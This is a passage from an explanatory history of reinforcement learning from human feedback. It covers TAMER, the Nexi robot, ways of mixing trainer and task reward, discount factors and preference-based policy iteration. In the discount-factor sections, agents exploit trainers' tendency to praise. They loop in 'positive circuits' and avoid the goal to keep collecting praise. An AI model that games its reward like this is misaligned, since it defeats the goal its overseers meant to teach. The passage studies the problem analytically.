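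There is a little evidence that the method was at least part of the problem. Knox and Stone's *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*, for a public demonstration in 2010, reported an improved algorithm whose final performance was "anecdotally five to ten times as high". That would be between 330 and 660 lines from the same kind of feedback. The estimate is informal, and even the upper figure is less than a five-hundredth of what the cross-entropy method achieved.

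They concluded that TAMER does better when an agent has few games to learn from, while unaided learners do better in the long run. For a physical machine, which may wear out or damage something while it learns, a decent policy after three games can be more useful than an excellent one after 3,000. When both trainer feedback and task reward are available, the obvious step is to learn from the trainer first and then from the reward. Knox and Stone went on to try this in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010).

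### Five behaviours for a robot

In the game experiments, the researchers set the goal, but a trainer should also be able to teach whatever behaviour she prefers. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) tested this in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, using a wheeled robot called Nexi. Nexi could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. It received the distance and angle to an object that the trainer could carry around. The trainer held a presentation remote with one button for +1 and another for −1. A third button switched learning on and off, and a fourth let the trainer stop the robot if it was about to hit something.

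To predict the feedback for an action, the program averaged the feedback from earlier occasions when Nexi had taken that action with the object in a similar position. It used more occasions as data accumulated, so that a single mistaken press would matter less. It also gave less weight to feedback from less similar positions. Otherwise one or two early punishments for moving forward might have stopped Nexi from ever moving forward again. When several actions had the same predicted feedback, Nexi repeated its last action. At the start it therefore picked an action at random and kept doing it until the trainer responded.

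The researchers also changed how the program handled delayed feedback. It credited steps taken 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the feedback, and it made each step's share a separate training example instead of blending the steps.

Knox taught the robot five behaviours, and Knox and colleagues report how long the successful sessions took:

| Behaviour | What the robot should do | Minutes with learning on | Total minutes |
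|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Approach the object and stop just in front of it | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach it and stop about two feet away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Turn until it faces the opposite direction | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object is in front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Magnetic control | Move as if the object repels it from behind | 7.3 | 16.4 |

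The program was the same in each case, and only the trainer's feedback and the way he moved the object differed. This is good evidence that the program was flexible, because no one had to write a reward function for a tantrum. The researchers believed this was the first time anyone had taught a robot using only feedback that a person gave freely. In one earlier project, the trainer had followed a fixed rule about when to reward and punish.

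The times are limited evidence. The only trainer was Knox, the lead researcher, who had designed TAMER and knew exactly how it would interpret each press. The table leaves out the sessions that failed, and the researchers didn't score numerically how well Nexi performed each behaviour. The times also don't show that "go to" was the hardest behaviour to teach, because Knox taught it first. When he taught the other four, he had another half day of experience, what he considered a better teaching strategy, and a repaired system.

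The repair addressed a tracking problem that doesn't arise in a simulation. Nexi located the object with infrared cameras around the room. When the trainer carried the object out of their range, the program kept using its last known position. If Knox then praised Nexi for turning towards the object, the program recorded the praise as if the object were still in its old position. This was the most common reason for failed sessions. The researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object, and Knox then taught the remaining four behaviours in four consecutive sessions.

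The timing of actions caused similar confusion. Nexi took a moment to speed up or slow down, so its visible movement lagged behind the program's choice of action. A trainer who saw the robot still turning might punish the turn when the program had already moved on to the next action. The researchers therefore made each turn last 2.5 seconds and every other action 1.5 seconds, long enough for a person to see what she was judging. A better model of the trainer's reaction time would not have fixed either problem, because in both cases the feedback was right about what the trainer saw but the program applied it to something else.

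Even when everything worked, Knox had to teach Nexi what to do in each position. To get the robot to go to the object, he had to reward turning when the object was off to one side, moving forward when it was straight ahead, and staying still when it was close. Praising the robot only when it arrived would have taught it to stay there, but not how to get there from across the room. If the agent looked further ahead than the next piece of feedback, a trainer could reward the outcome and let the agent work out how to reach it. By then Knox had begun to study how far ahead the agent should look, and in his dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward* (Knox, 2012), he described TAMER as just one solution to the problem of learning from a trainer.

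## Task rewards, time horizons and the trainer's attention, 2010 to 2015

TAMER agents learned quickly, but agents that learned from a task reward often overtook them. Knox and Stone's explanation was that a task reward is correct by definition but may arrive only at the end of a long game, whereas a trainer comments on moves as they happen but makes mistakes, gets bored and often has low standards. Knox and Stone therefore looked for ways to use both signals.

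### Eight ways to combine the two signals

In their 2010 experiments, Knox and Stone let the trainer finish first. Her session produced a model, $\hat{H}(s,a)$, that predicts her feedback for any action. A standard reinforcement learner then learned from the task reward with some help from this model. The researchers tried eight kinds of help, and these four worked best:

| Technique | Formula | Where the trainer's model has an effect |
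|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | $R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \beta\hat{H}(s,a)$ | On the reward the agent learns from |
| Q augmentation | $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \beta\hat{H}(s,a)$ | On both learning and the choice of action |
| Action biasing | $a = \arg\max_{a'}[Q(s,a') + \beta\hat{H}(s,a')]$ | Only on the choice of action |
| Control sharing | With probability $\min(\beta,1)$, $a = \arg\max_{a'}\hat{H}(s,a')$; otherwise the learner chooses | Only on the choice of action |

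The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the trainer's influence. Except in Q augmentation, it shrank by 2% after every episode, so it halved about every 34 episodes.

The other four techniques gave the agent the predicted feedback as an extra input, set its initial Q-values to match the predictions, added "do what the trainer would like best" to its list of actions, or turned the predictions into a potential for each state. The extra input consistently made the agent perform worse than it did without a trainer. The potential had the least effect, which Knox and Stone took as a sign that feedback mostly compares the actions available in a state and contains little information about which states are good. They added that the trainers might have adapted to TAMER, which does not use information about states.

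Knox and Stone tested each technique on Mountain Car, with a reward of −1 per time step, in at least 30 runs of 500 episodes. The models came from two of the 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on this task the year before, one typical trainer and the most successful one. The learner was Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that had earlier been compared with TAMER. With the typical trainer's model, several combinations beat both Sarsa alone and TAMER alone, over the whole run and in the last 100 episodes. Most of the combinations that finished ahead of Sarsa stayed ahead when Sarsa was given twice as many episodes. With the best trainer's model, only action biasing and control sharing earned more reward over the whole run than TAMER alone.

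These gains depended on the learner's starting Q-values. As with Torrey and Taylor's students, high starting values led the agent to choose untried actions over the recommended ones. In a task where every reward is −1, even 0 is a high starting value, so Knox and Stone started the Q-values at about −120, roughly the return of a good policy. Sarsa alone did better with the high starting values, and they used that stronger version for the comparison.

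### Why influencing choices worked better than changing rewards

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, tested the four successful techniques again on Mountain Car and on a second task, cart pole. In cart pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it and earns +1 for every step the pole stays up. One of the researchers trained the model for this task. Knox and Stone also tried each technique with a range of values for $\beta$, because a real user wouldn't know the best value beforehand.

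Action biasing and control sharing beat both Sarsa alone and TAMER alone in Mountain Car and cart pole, in total reward and in final performance. Q augmentation also beat both baselines in cart pole, but it earned significantly less reward than action biasing and control sharing. Reward shaping improved on Sarsa in Mountain Car but made no significant difference in cart pole, even with the best value of $\beta$ tested. The ranking was much the same for how badly each technique did with a poor choice of $\beta$ and for how wide its range of useful values was.

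This result was awkward because researchers usually proposed reward shaping. Sophie's program had used a direct form of it, adding each of the trainer's messages to the game's own reward.

In the corridor, reward shaping can make it best for the agent never to finish. Suppose the model predicts +1 for a step right and −0.5 for a step left, with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent in cell 4 gets 2 by finishing, 1 from the task and 1 from the model. If it shuttles between cells 4 and 3 instead, it gets −0.5, +1, −0.5, +1 and so on, for a discounted return of about 2.11. Because $\beta$ shrinks only at the end of an episode, it would stay at 1 for as long as the agent kept shuttling.

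Under action biasing, the agent learns its Q-values from the task reward alone. In cell 4, these are 1 for going right and 0.81 for going left. With the model's contribution added, the agent compares totals of 2 and 0.31, so it goes right and finishes.

Action biasing also limits the harm from a bad trainer. If the model had the two directions in cell 3 reversed, the agent would compare $0.9 - 0.5\beta$ for going right with $0.729 + \beta$ for going left. An agent that had already learned accurate Q-values would start going right after 108 episodes, once $\beta$ fell below 0.114. Under reward shaping, the mistake would also have entered the Q-values, and the agent would need more experience to remove it.

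Knox and Stone's explanation is similar. People use reward shaping to guide exploration, but it does so only indirectly, by changing the reward. Action biasing and control sharing guide exploration directly and let the agent learn accurate values from experience. Q augmentation, which is nearly equivalent to Wiewiora's look-ahead advice, both guides exploration directly and changes the reward, and its performance fell in between. The explanation is convincing, but the evidence for the ranking is limited to two small tasks, one learning algorithm and models from three trainers, one of them a researcher.

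### Stepping in while the agent learns

So far the trainer had to finish before the reinforcement learning began, so she couldn't respond to mistakes that the agent made later. Knox and Stone's 2012 paper also let her step in at any time. This requires a $\beta$ that is large where she has recently been training the agent and small elsewhere. They calculated it as

$$\beta = c\,\frac{e \cdot f}{\|f\|_1}$$

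Here $f$ is a list of features of the current situation, each between 0 and 1, and $e$ holds a trace for each feature. While the trainer is training the agent, each trace rises by 0.2 times its feature's value, up to a maximum of 1. Otherwise, all the traces decay. The constant $c$ sets the maximum influence the trainer can have.

With one feature per cell of the corridor, five steps of training in cell 3 would raise that cell's trace from 0 to 1, so $\beta$ there would equal $c$. In cell 1, where she had never trained the agent, $\beta$ would be 0 and the agent would act on its Q-values alone. The gradual rise lets her influence the agent without her first key press overriding everything it had learned from the task reward.

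One of the researchers did all the training. A session took about 8 minutes in Mountain Car and 15 in cart pole. It began either with the first episode or after the agent had learned alone for 20 or 25 episodes. Because every run needed a new session, there were only three runs per condition. Action biasing and control sharing each outperformed Sarsa on both tasks. Relative to the variation between runs, the advantage was smallest for control sharing with late training in cart pole, where the agents still earned almost twice as much reward as Sarsa.

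Training from the start gave the highest reward over a whole run. Knox and Stone also tested whether a trainer who arrives late should keep what the agent has learned or start again from scratch, by comparing the agents from the moment training began. Agents that had first learned alone did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth. Knox and Stone wrote that this conclusively showed the benefit of late training. That is a strong claim, since they had only three runs per condition and had themselves called that too few for statistical significance.

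### How far ahead an agent should look

When a trainer's feedback is the only reward, the designer still has to choose a discount factor. Knox and Stone noticed in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) that earlier projects had all chosen low values without discussing the choice. Some of the values were unpublished, and Knox and Stone had to ask for them by email. TAMER used a discount factor of 0, Cobot 0.7 and Sophie 0.75, while designers who program a task reward rarely go below 0.9. One project, which trained a controller for an artificial limb, used 0.99, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for 13% of its value.

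A low discount factor is easier for the agent but harder for the trainer, who has to teach it what to do in every situation, as Knox did with Nexi. An agent with a higher discount factor looks further ahead, so it might also find a better route to the goal than its trainer knew, or a new route if something blocked the old one.

The trouble comes from people's tendency to praise more than they blame. Sophie's trainers had done this, and Knox and Stone found the same habit among 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 in Tetris and 19 in Mountain Car. Total praise outweighed total blame for 45 of them and equalled it for the other. Even the trainers of the eight Tetris agents that couldn't clear 10 lines a game had given more praise than blame.

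An agent that looks far ahead can exploit this generosity. In the corridor, take a trainer who gives +1 for every step right and −0.5 for every step left, with no task reward. She judges every move correctly. From cell 4, finishing is worth 1, because the episode ends and the feedback stops. Stepping back and forth forever is worth

$$-0.5 + \gamma - 0.5\gamma^2 + \gamma^3 - \dots = \frac{\gamma - 0.5}{1-\gamma^2}$$

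| Discount factor | Value of finishing | Value of stepping back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.11 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

Above a discount factor of about 0.82, the agent maximizes this trainer's feedback by looping forever and never reaching the goal. Knox and Stone called such a loop a positive circuit. A larger reward for the last step would help at a discount factor of 0.9, but at 1 no finite reward would be enough. The trainer could prevent the loop by blaming each step left as strongly as she praises each step right, since the feedback for a round trip would then add up to zero or less. Knox and Stone suspected that people would find it very unnatural to keep every possible loop from yielding positive total reward.

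### Agents that avoided the goal

Their first test used the models of all 19 Mountain Car trainers. An agent learned from each model at a range of discount factors, treating the predicted feedback as its reward, for 4,000 episodes of up to 400 steps each. The agents ended up with the worst possible performance for all 19 models at a discount factor of 1, and for 18 at 0.99. Yet with every model, the agent received more predicted feedback per episode at a discount factor of 1 than at 0. The researchers watched agents trained with five of the models, and each agent was going round in a loop.

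These trainers had trained TAMER agents, which try to maximize only the next piece of feedback. They might have given different feedback to an agent that planned further ahead. So in their second experiment, Knox and Stone had people train agents that already used the discount factor being tested.

The task was a grid of 30 cells with walls, in which the shortest route to the goal takes 19 moves. The agent learned a model of the feedback as TAMER does, and it also knew where each move would lead. About 40 times per move, it recalculated the value of every cell:

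$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a\Big[\hat{H}(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, named this algorithm VI-TAMER, after value iteration, the calculation it uses. It was designed to keep the agent's behaviour close to the best possible for its current model of the feedback, so that if the agent failed, the researchers could attribute the failure to its objective and not to slow learning.

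They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to teach the robot to find water as fast as possible. Each person trained one agent until it had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained, with 7 to 10 for each discount factor. Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose from 0 to 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. Agents were significantly less likely to reach the goal all five times at 0.9 ($p = 0.03$) and at 1 ($p = 0.0006$) than at 0.

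Within each group, the agents that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to blame than any of the agents that did. Every trainer gave more praise than blame at a discount factor of 0, but most gave more blame than praise at 0.99 and 1. Some trainers had probably adapted to how their agents behaved, and one whose agent had a discount factor of 0.9 remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work.

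Knox and Stone then searched the 42 learned models for loops with positive total feedback and found at least one in 35 of them. Half of the trainers who had given more blame than praise had still created such a loop. So the positive bias doesn't have to be strong to cause trouble, because too much praise in one part of the grid is enough.

A designer could solve this by making all feedback negative, so that the agent would always benefit from ending the episode. Knox and Stone rejected the idea because it treats every ending as a success. A trainer could no longer teach the agent that some endings, such as falling off a cliff, are bad.

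### Removing the end of the episode

An agent in a loop avoids the goal because reaching it would end the praise, not because it misinterprets the feedback. In a further experiment, Knox and Stone therefore made the task continuing. The agent treated reaching the goal as an ordinary move back to the start, so feedback from the next attempt counted towards the value of the move that finished the previous attempt.

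In the corridor, the step right from cell 4 would now lead to cell 1. An agent that always goes right earns +1 at every step, which is worth 10 at a discount factor of 0.9, while shuttling is still worth 2.11. If a trainer adds 0.3 to all her feedback in a task that never ends, the value of every policy rises by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. In an episodic task, the same addition favours policies that take longer to finish.

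With 107 trainers on the same grid, success no longer fell as the discount factor rose. Agents with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 did about equally well, and those at 0.99 had the highest rate of complete success. Agents at 1 did somewhat worse, as the researchers expected, because without discounting the total reward in an endless task has no limit. They described the result at 0.99 as the first time an agent that looks far ahead had learned successfully from a person's feedback.

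Knox and Stone ran two further tests, without a trainer, to see whether the discount factor still mattered among agents that had learned to reach the goal. In the first, they started the agents in ten cells away from the shortest route. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of 19 agents found the goal from all ten, and success was lower at lower discount factors. In the second, they blocked the shortest route just before the goal. Nine of the 19 agents at 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 at 0.9, one of 12 at 1, and none at 0 or 0.7.

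The far-sighted agents had therefore learned something about where the goal was, as well as which move to make in each cell. Part of their advantage came from the map of the grid that VI-TAMER had from the start. An agent with a discount factor of 0 has the same map but never uses it, because it doesn't consider where a move leads. The researchers pointed out that the agents with a discount factor of 0.99 might also have visited more of the test cells during training.

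Recalculating every value is easy with 30 cells, but impossible in a game like Tetris. Knox and Stone therefore tested a version that plans ahead only from the agent's current state, as most practical methods do. In the continuing task, with a discount factor of 0.99, 19 people trained this version and 22 trained VI-TAMER. The agents that planned locally were much less likely to complete ten trips to the goal within the session ($p = 0.0001$). They took an average of 272 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 93 for the VI-TAMER agents.

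The positive bias seems to have caused this problem too. All values start at zero, and an agent that receives mostly praise raises the values of the cells it visits and plans through. Cells further away stay at zero, so the agent prefers the cells it already knows and stays near them. It never gets near the goal, so the trainer can't praise it there. Knox and Stone also added a failure cell to the grid and saw broadly the same patterns, though with weaker statistical support. They had shown that people could train a far-sighted agent, but only in a world small enough for it to plan completely.

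### More feedback, worse learning

All of these methods need someone to keep giving feedback by pressing keys. In *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues summarise earlier research as showing that people give a lot of feedback early in training and very little after that, as TAMER's Tetris trainers had done. The obvious remedy is to get people to give more feedback.

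In 2012, Knox and colleagues tested agents that responded to sparse recent feedback by choosing actions they rated as worse, in effect punishing the trainer for not paying attention. Li, Hung and colleagues report in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* that these agents received feedback more often than ordinary TAMER agents but performed worse. The experiment was one of two psychological studies that Knox describes in *Learning from human-generated reward*; the other changed the role that trainers believed they had.

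One possible reason is that much of the extra feedback was for actions the agent already rated as bad and took only to prompt feedback, so it learned little from the resulting −1. The agent also played worse than it could, so the trainer may have misjudged what it still needed to learn.

In 2013, Li and colleagues had 51 people train TAMER agents to play Tetris with one of three interfaces. The control group saw only the game. The other two groups also saw a bar chart above the board, which showed either how well the agent had done in its past and current games or how uncertain it was about each placement. The researchers expected both charts to make people train for longer and give more feedback, and so produce better agents.

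To calculate uncertainty, the program looked for the three most similar states in which the agent had already received feedback and measured their distances $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ from the current state, nearest first:

$$U = 0.55\,d_1 + 0.3\,d_2 + 0.15\,d_3$$

If the distances are 2, 4 and 6, the uncertainty is 3.2. When the trainer gives feedback, the current state joins the list at a distance of 0, so the three distances become 0, 2 and 4 and the uncertainty drops to 1.2. The drop is the same whether she praises or criticizes the placement, and whether or not she is right. Li and colleagues chose this simple measure because they expected it to draw the most feedback.

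People trained for longer and gave more feedback with either chart than without one, and they gave the most with the uncertainty chart. But only the performance chart led to better agents. Agents whose trainers saw the uncertainty chart did worse than those in the control group.

| Interface | Amount of feedback | Agent's performance |
|---|---|---|
| Game only | Least | Middle |
| Game and uncertainty | Most | Worst |
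| Game and performance | Middle | Best |

Li and colleagues explained this with a saying from management research, "you get what you measure". People who saw a bar for uncertainty worked on making it shorter, which took only a key press, while people who saw a score had to make the agent play better to improve it. The researchers also mapped the states in which people gave feedback. People who saw the performance chart concentrated their feedback in a few groups of similar states, while people in the other two conditions were much less selective. Trainers who watched the score may have found the situations where the agent's play needed correcting, but the map doesn't establish that this selectiveness caused the better play.

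An agent's uncertainty may still be useful for deciding where it needs feedback, despite the uncertainty chart's failure. The chart measured only how unfamiliar a state was. An unfamiliar state may have an obviously good placement, and the agent may still choose wrongly in a familiar one. The chart also left the decision to the trainer, who had to notice the tall bars and respond while pieces were falling.

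Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues cite earlier findings that people's engagement changes greatly when the agent's display compares its performance with that of other trainers' agents. This is an easy way to hold people's attention, but it requires other trainers and a score to compare, and both are missing when someone trains an agent to suit her own taste.

Knox and Stone describe a system by Judah and colleagues that alternated between letting the agent practise and asking a person to label its recorded actions good or bad. People did not have to react in real time, but the results were mixed and some participants became frustrated. Judah and colleagues thought a more interactive design would help. Knox and Stone suggested that giving feedback takes less expertise and mental effort than demonstrating a task, but they offered this as speculation. Their experiments compared different ways of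 using feedback and did not include a group that taught by demonstration.

Most of these studies had a few dozen participants. The largest, at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, had 561. Li, Hung and Whiteson report in *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* that TAMER agents could learn to play Infinite Mario, a platform game, from these trainers. A museum visitor trains an agent only once, so a study like this can show that members of the public can teach an agent, but not that they would keep doing it at home for weeks. The best evidence on that still came from Cobot, most of whose users had lost interest soon after they started.

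## Learning from comparisons: policy iteration and policy learning, 2011 to 2012

The trainers of Cobot, Sophie and the TAMER agents all gave feedback as numbers, sometimes just +1 or −1. At a 2011 conference in Athens, two research groups presented methods that learn from comparisons instead. A German group used comparisons between the actions available in a situation, and a French group used comparisons between complete robot runs. Their papers began the field now called preference-based reinforcement learning.

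### A death scored as −60

Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues argued in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011) that designers often have to make rewards up. Their main example was *Reinforcement Learning Design for Cancer Clinical Trials* (Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng, 2009), which used reinforcement learning to choose drug doses for simulated patients. The reward had to combine tumour size, the patient's wellness and death, which took four thresholds and eight scores. A death scored −60. According to Cheng and colleagues, the designers themselves noticed that these numbers strongly influenced the results.

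Any finite score for a death also implies a trade-off between deaths and other outcomes, which the designer may never have meant to endorse. If a smaller tumour earned 5, for instance, an agent that maximises expected reward would accept one more death in return for thirteen smaller tumours.

The learner also does not always need a number. In a board game, a short look ahead may show that one move is probably better than another long before anyone can tell by how much. In football, a corner kick is better than a throw-in and worse than a goal, but the differences are hard to quantify.

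*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) turned to comparisons because of a problem in swarm robotics, where many small, cheap robots work together. A person may know what task the swarm should complete, but she often can't demonstrate what each robot should do because she doesn't know. She can still tell which of two attempts was better.

### Outcomes that nobody can rank

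A task reward puts all trajectories in a single order, because each has a return and any two returns can be compared. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) dropped this requirement in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, an extended version of the German group's paper. They assumed only a partial order, in which trajectory $\sigma$ may be at least as good as $\sigma'$, written $\sigma \sqsupseteq \sigma'$. If this holds in one direction only, one trajectory is better. If it holds in both directions, they are equally good, and if it holds in neither, they are incomparable. For example, a treatment that leaves a small tumour but makes the patient very ill may be incomparable with one that leaves a large tumour but makes the patient only slightly ill.

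A learner has to choose between policies, though, and a policy can lead to different trajectories by chance. The usual solution is to compare average returns, but there is no average without numbers. Fürnkranz and colleagues used stochastic dominance, in a version for partial orders that William Massey had worked out in 1987. Let $\{\sigma\}^{\uparrow}$ be the set of all trajectories that are at least as good as $\sigma$. A policy with probabilities $P$ then dominates a policy with probabilities $P'$ if

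$$P(\{\sigma\}^{\uparrow}) \ge P'(\{\sigma\}^{\uparrow}) \quad \text{for every trajectory } \sigma$$

In words, whichever trajectory is taken as the standard, the first policy is at least as likely to meet it.

Their example has four outcomes. D is the best, A is the worst, and B and C lie between them and are incomparable. In the cancer problem, D could be a small tumour with few side effects, B a small tumour with severe side effects, C a large tumour with few side effects, and A the patient's death.

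| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the first policy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Probability under the second policy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| First policy: this outcome or better | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Second policy: this outcome or better | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

"B or better" means B or D, since C isn't at least as good as B. The first policy scores 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. It scores at least as high in every column, so it dominates.

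Often neither policy dominates the other. If the second policy led to A with probability 0.1, to B with 0.8 and to D with 0.1, it would be more likely than the first to reach B or better, but less likely to reach D. There may then be several optimal policies, meaning ones that no other policy dominates.

The definition can also rank a treatment that kills half the patients above one that everybody survives. Suppose the first treatment leads to A, death, half the time and to D the other half, while the second leads to B half the time and to C the other half. Both treatments have a 0.5 probability of reaching B or better and a 0.5 probability of reaching C or better, but only the first ever reaches D, so it dominates. The formula leaves out the probability of "B, C or D", which is survival. Fürnkranz and colleagues offered their collection of sets only as one reasonable choice. A designer could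 avoid this result by adding the survival set, but would first have to notice that it was missing.

### Learning to rank actions

The German group's algorithm doesn't calculate dominance between policies. It compares actions, one state at a time, by trying them out in a simulator. The method it extends, approximate policy iteration, already did this with numerical rewards. The new version works as follows:

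1. It starts with a random policy and a sample of states.
2. In each of these states, it simulates taking one action and then following the current policy to the end. It does this several times for every action. Each of these simulations is a roll-out.
3. For each pair of actions, it compares the roll-outs. If one action clearly comes out ahead, the program records the pair, for example "in this state, right is better than left".
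4. From all the recorded pairs, it learns to rank the actions in any state. The new policy is to take the action at the top of the ranking.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with the new policy, until the policy stops changing or a fixed number of rounds is over.

In the corridor example, the current policy flips a coin at every step, and shorter runs count as better. From cell 3, the agent needs an average of 8 more moves to reach the goal after a step right, and 18 after a step left. A single roll-out after a step left may still be shorter than one after a step right, so the program needs several before it can record that right is better. The same happens in the other cells, and after one round the policy is to go right everywhere.

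The fourth step uses a technique from outside reinforcement learning, label ranking. An ordinary classifier assigns one label to each example. A label ranker puts all the labels in order, and here the labels are the actions. The researchers trained a separate small model for each pair of actions, so $k$ actions need $k(k-1)/2$ models. Given a state, the model for actions $i$ and $j$ produces a number $f_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, which counts as a vote for $i$, and the remainder, $1 - f_{ij}$, counts as a vote for $j$. The ranking follows the total votes:

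$$F(i) = \sum_{j \ne i} f_{ij}$$

With three possible doses, for example, the model for low against medium might give 0.3 to low, the model for low against high 0.6 to low, and the model for medium against high 0.8 to medium. Low then has 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 votes, medium has 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5, and high has 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the ranking is medium, low, high.

Cheng and colleagues saw this as a compromise between two older approaches. Q-learning estimates a value for every action, which is more than an agent needs to choose well. A classifier that predicts only the best action doesn't indicate what else to try. A ranking also provides a second choice, which could guide exploration. The number of models is a drawback, since 17 actions already require 136, and Fürnkranz and colleagues advised against this kind of ranker for problems with very many actions.

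### What the extra pairs were worth

The older method recorded an example only when one action was significantly better than all the others. If two actions were equally good and the rest much worse, it discarded everything it had learned about that state. The new method could still record that both good actions were better than each of the bad ones.

The researchers measured the difference on two standard problems with a task reward. In one, a cart has to balance a pendulum, and the other was Mountain Car. They also made versions with more actions by adding intermediate strengths of push. The program preferred whichever action had the higher average reward in its roll-outs, so no person compared anything. Fürnkranz and colleagues report how much of the information each method could use:

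| Task | Actions | States used, best action only | States used, all pairs | Possible pairs used, best action only | Possible pairs used, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 59% | 74% | 39% | 63% |
| Pendulum | 5 | 40% | 76% | 16% | 58% |
| Pendulum | 9 | 27% | 78% | 6% | 54% |
| Mountain Car | 3 | 32% | 45% | 21% | 35% |
| Mountain Car | 5 | 23% | 51% | 9% | 31% |
| Mountain Car | 9 | 15% | 54% | 3% | 28% |

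With nine actions, one is rarely clearly better than all the others, because pushes of similar strength have almost the same effect. But there are often at least two actions that differ clearly from each other.

A policy counted as successful if it balanced the pendulum for more than 1,000 steps or got the car to the goal in fewer than 75. The researchers ran each method 750 times for each version of a task, across 75 combinations of settings. As the number of actions grew, the method that used all pairs succeeded significantly more often than the older one and usually needed less simulation. Its best success rate stayed about the same from 3 actions to 17, while the older method's fell. A third method used the label ranker but recorded only pairs that involved a clear winner. Its success rate also fell, so the improvement came from the extra pairs and not from the ranker.

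This is good evidence that comparisons between mediocre actions are worth keeping, even where a task reward exists. But it gives little indication of how many comparisons a person would have to make. With nine actions there are 36 pairs in every state, and the researchers sampled up to 200 states in each round. They also tested a variant that compares only two randomly chosen actions per state. It learned about as much from each recorded pair but used more simulation, because ten roll-outs can yield up to 20 pairs if they cover five actions in each of two states, but at most 5 if they cover two actions in each of five states. For a person who judges one pair at a time, the number of pairs would matter more than the amount of simulation.

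Fürnkranz and colleagues had chess annotations in mind as a source of human judgements. Experts annotate published games with standard symbols, from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move, and use other symbols to show who stands better in a position. The symbols give an order but not a scale, since nobody has defined how many more games a "good" move wins than a "dubious" one. However, the algorithm generates its own states and roll-outs, and the annotations cover only moves that someone had already chosen to discuss. The group left the use of chess annotations to later work.

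### Choosing doses without a reward

For the second experiment, the group returned to the cancer model that had provided the −60. A patient has a tumour size $Y$ and a level of toxicity $X$, which stands for the drug's side effects. Each month for six months, the policy chooses a dose $D$ between 0 and 1. As long as there is a tumour, the two quantities then change by

$$\Delta Y = 0.15\max(X, X_0) - 1.2\,(D - 0.5)$$

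$$\Delta X = 0.1\max(Y, Y_0) + 1.2\,(D - 0.5)$$

where $X_0$ and $Y_0$ are the values at the start of the treatment. Raising the dose by 0.1 therefore takes 0.12 off the tumour and adds 0.12 to the toxicity. A patient who starts with a tumour of 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5 has these values a month later:

| Dose | Tumour size | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.06 | 0.17 |
| 1.0 | 0.98 | 1.25 |

The risk of death depends on the sum of the two, which is the same in both rows. Over several months, a policy can still lower the risk in ways that a constant dose cannot. For example, it can give high doses until the tumour has gone and low doses afterwards, because in this model the tumour does not return.

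Cheng and colleagues replaced the reward with three rules for comparing courses of treatment. A course that the patient survives is better than one that ends in death. Two courses that both end in death are incomparable. If the patient survives both, one is at least as good as the other only if its final tumour size and its highest toxicity are both no greater. In each state, the program compared each pair of doses (from 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0) using ten pairs of roll-outs, and recorded a preference if one dose won significantly more often.

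The group trained the policy on 1,000 simulated patients and tested it on 200 new ones. No mixture of the four constant doses, such as giving half the patients one dose and half another, could match the learned policy on both average tumour size and average toxicity. Such a mixture could match a policy of random doses. The learned policy also had the lowest death rate of the six policies, by a significant margin.

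Constant and random doses are weak baselines, however. The experiment shows that a learner can reach a sensible policy without a number like −60, but not that leaving it out led to better treatment, because the group didn't compare its policy with one learned from the original reward.

Leaving out the numbers also didn't remove the trade-offs. Suppose that in nine of ten pairs of roll-outs, one dose leads to a slightly smaller tumour and slightly less toxicity, but in the tenth it leads to a death that the other dose avoids. The program records the first dose as better, because it counts wins without weighing how much each one matters, and 9 to 1 easily passes the significance test. Comparing the policies by dominance would have left the two doses incomparable, since the second has the higher chance of survival.

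When two doses are incomparable, the program records nothing, but the label ranker still puts all four in order by generalising from states where the doses could be compared. How much toxicity to accept for a smaller tumour then depends on the learning method, not on a decision by a doctor, patient or designer. With −60, the trade-off was at least explicit, so someone could object to it.

As in the first experiment, a program made all the judgements. A person would have had to make 60 for each state, ten for each of six pairs of doses. A thousand states would take 60,000 judgements, and every new round of the algorithm would require another set.

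### A robot that shows its attempts

Akrour and colleagues designed their method around the trainer's time. They wanted a robot to learn from somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred judgements. To begin, the robot shows the trainer two quite different policies, and she says which is better. After that, the method repeats four steps:

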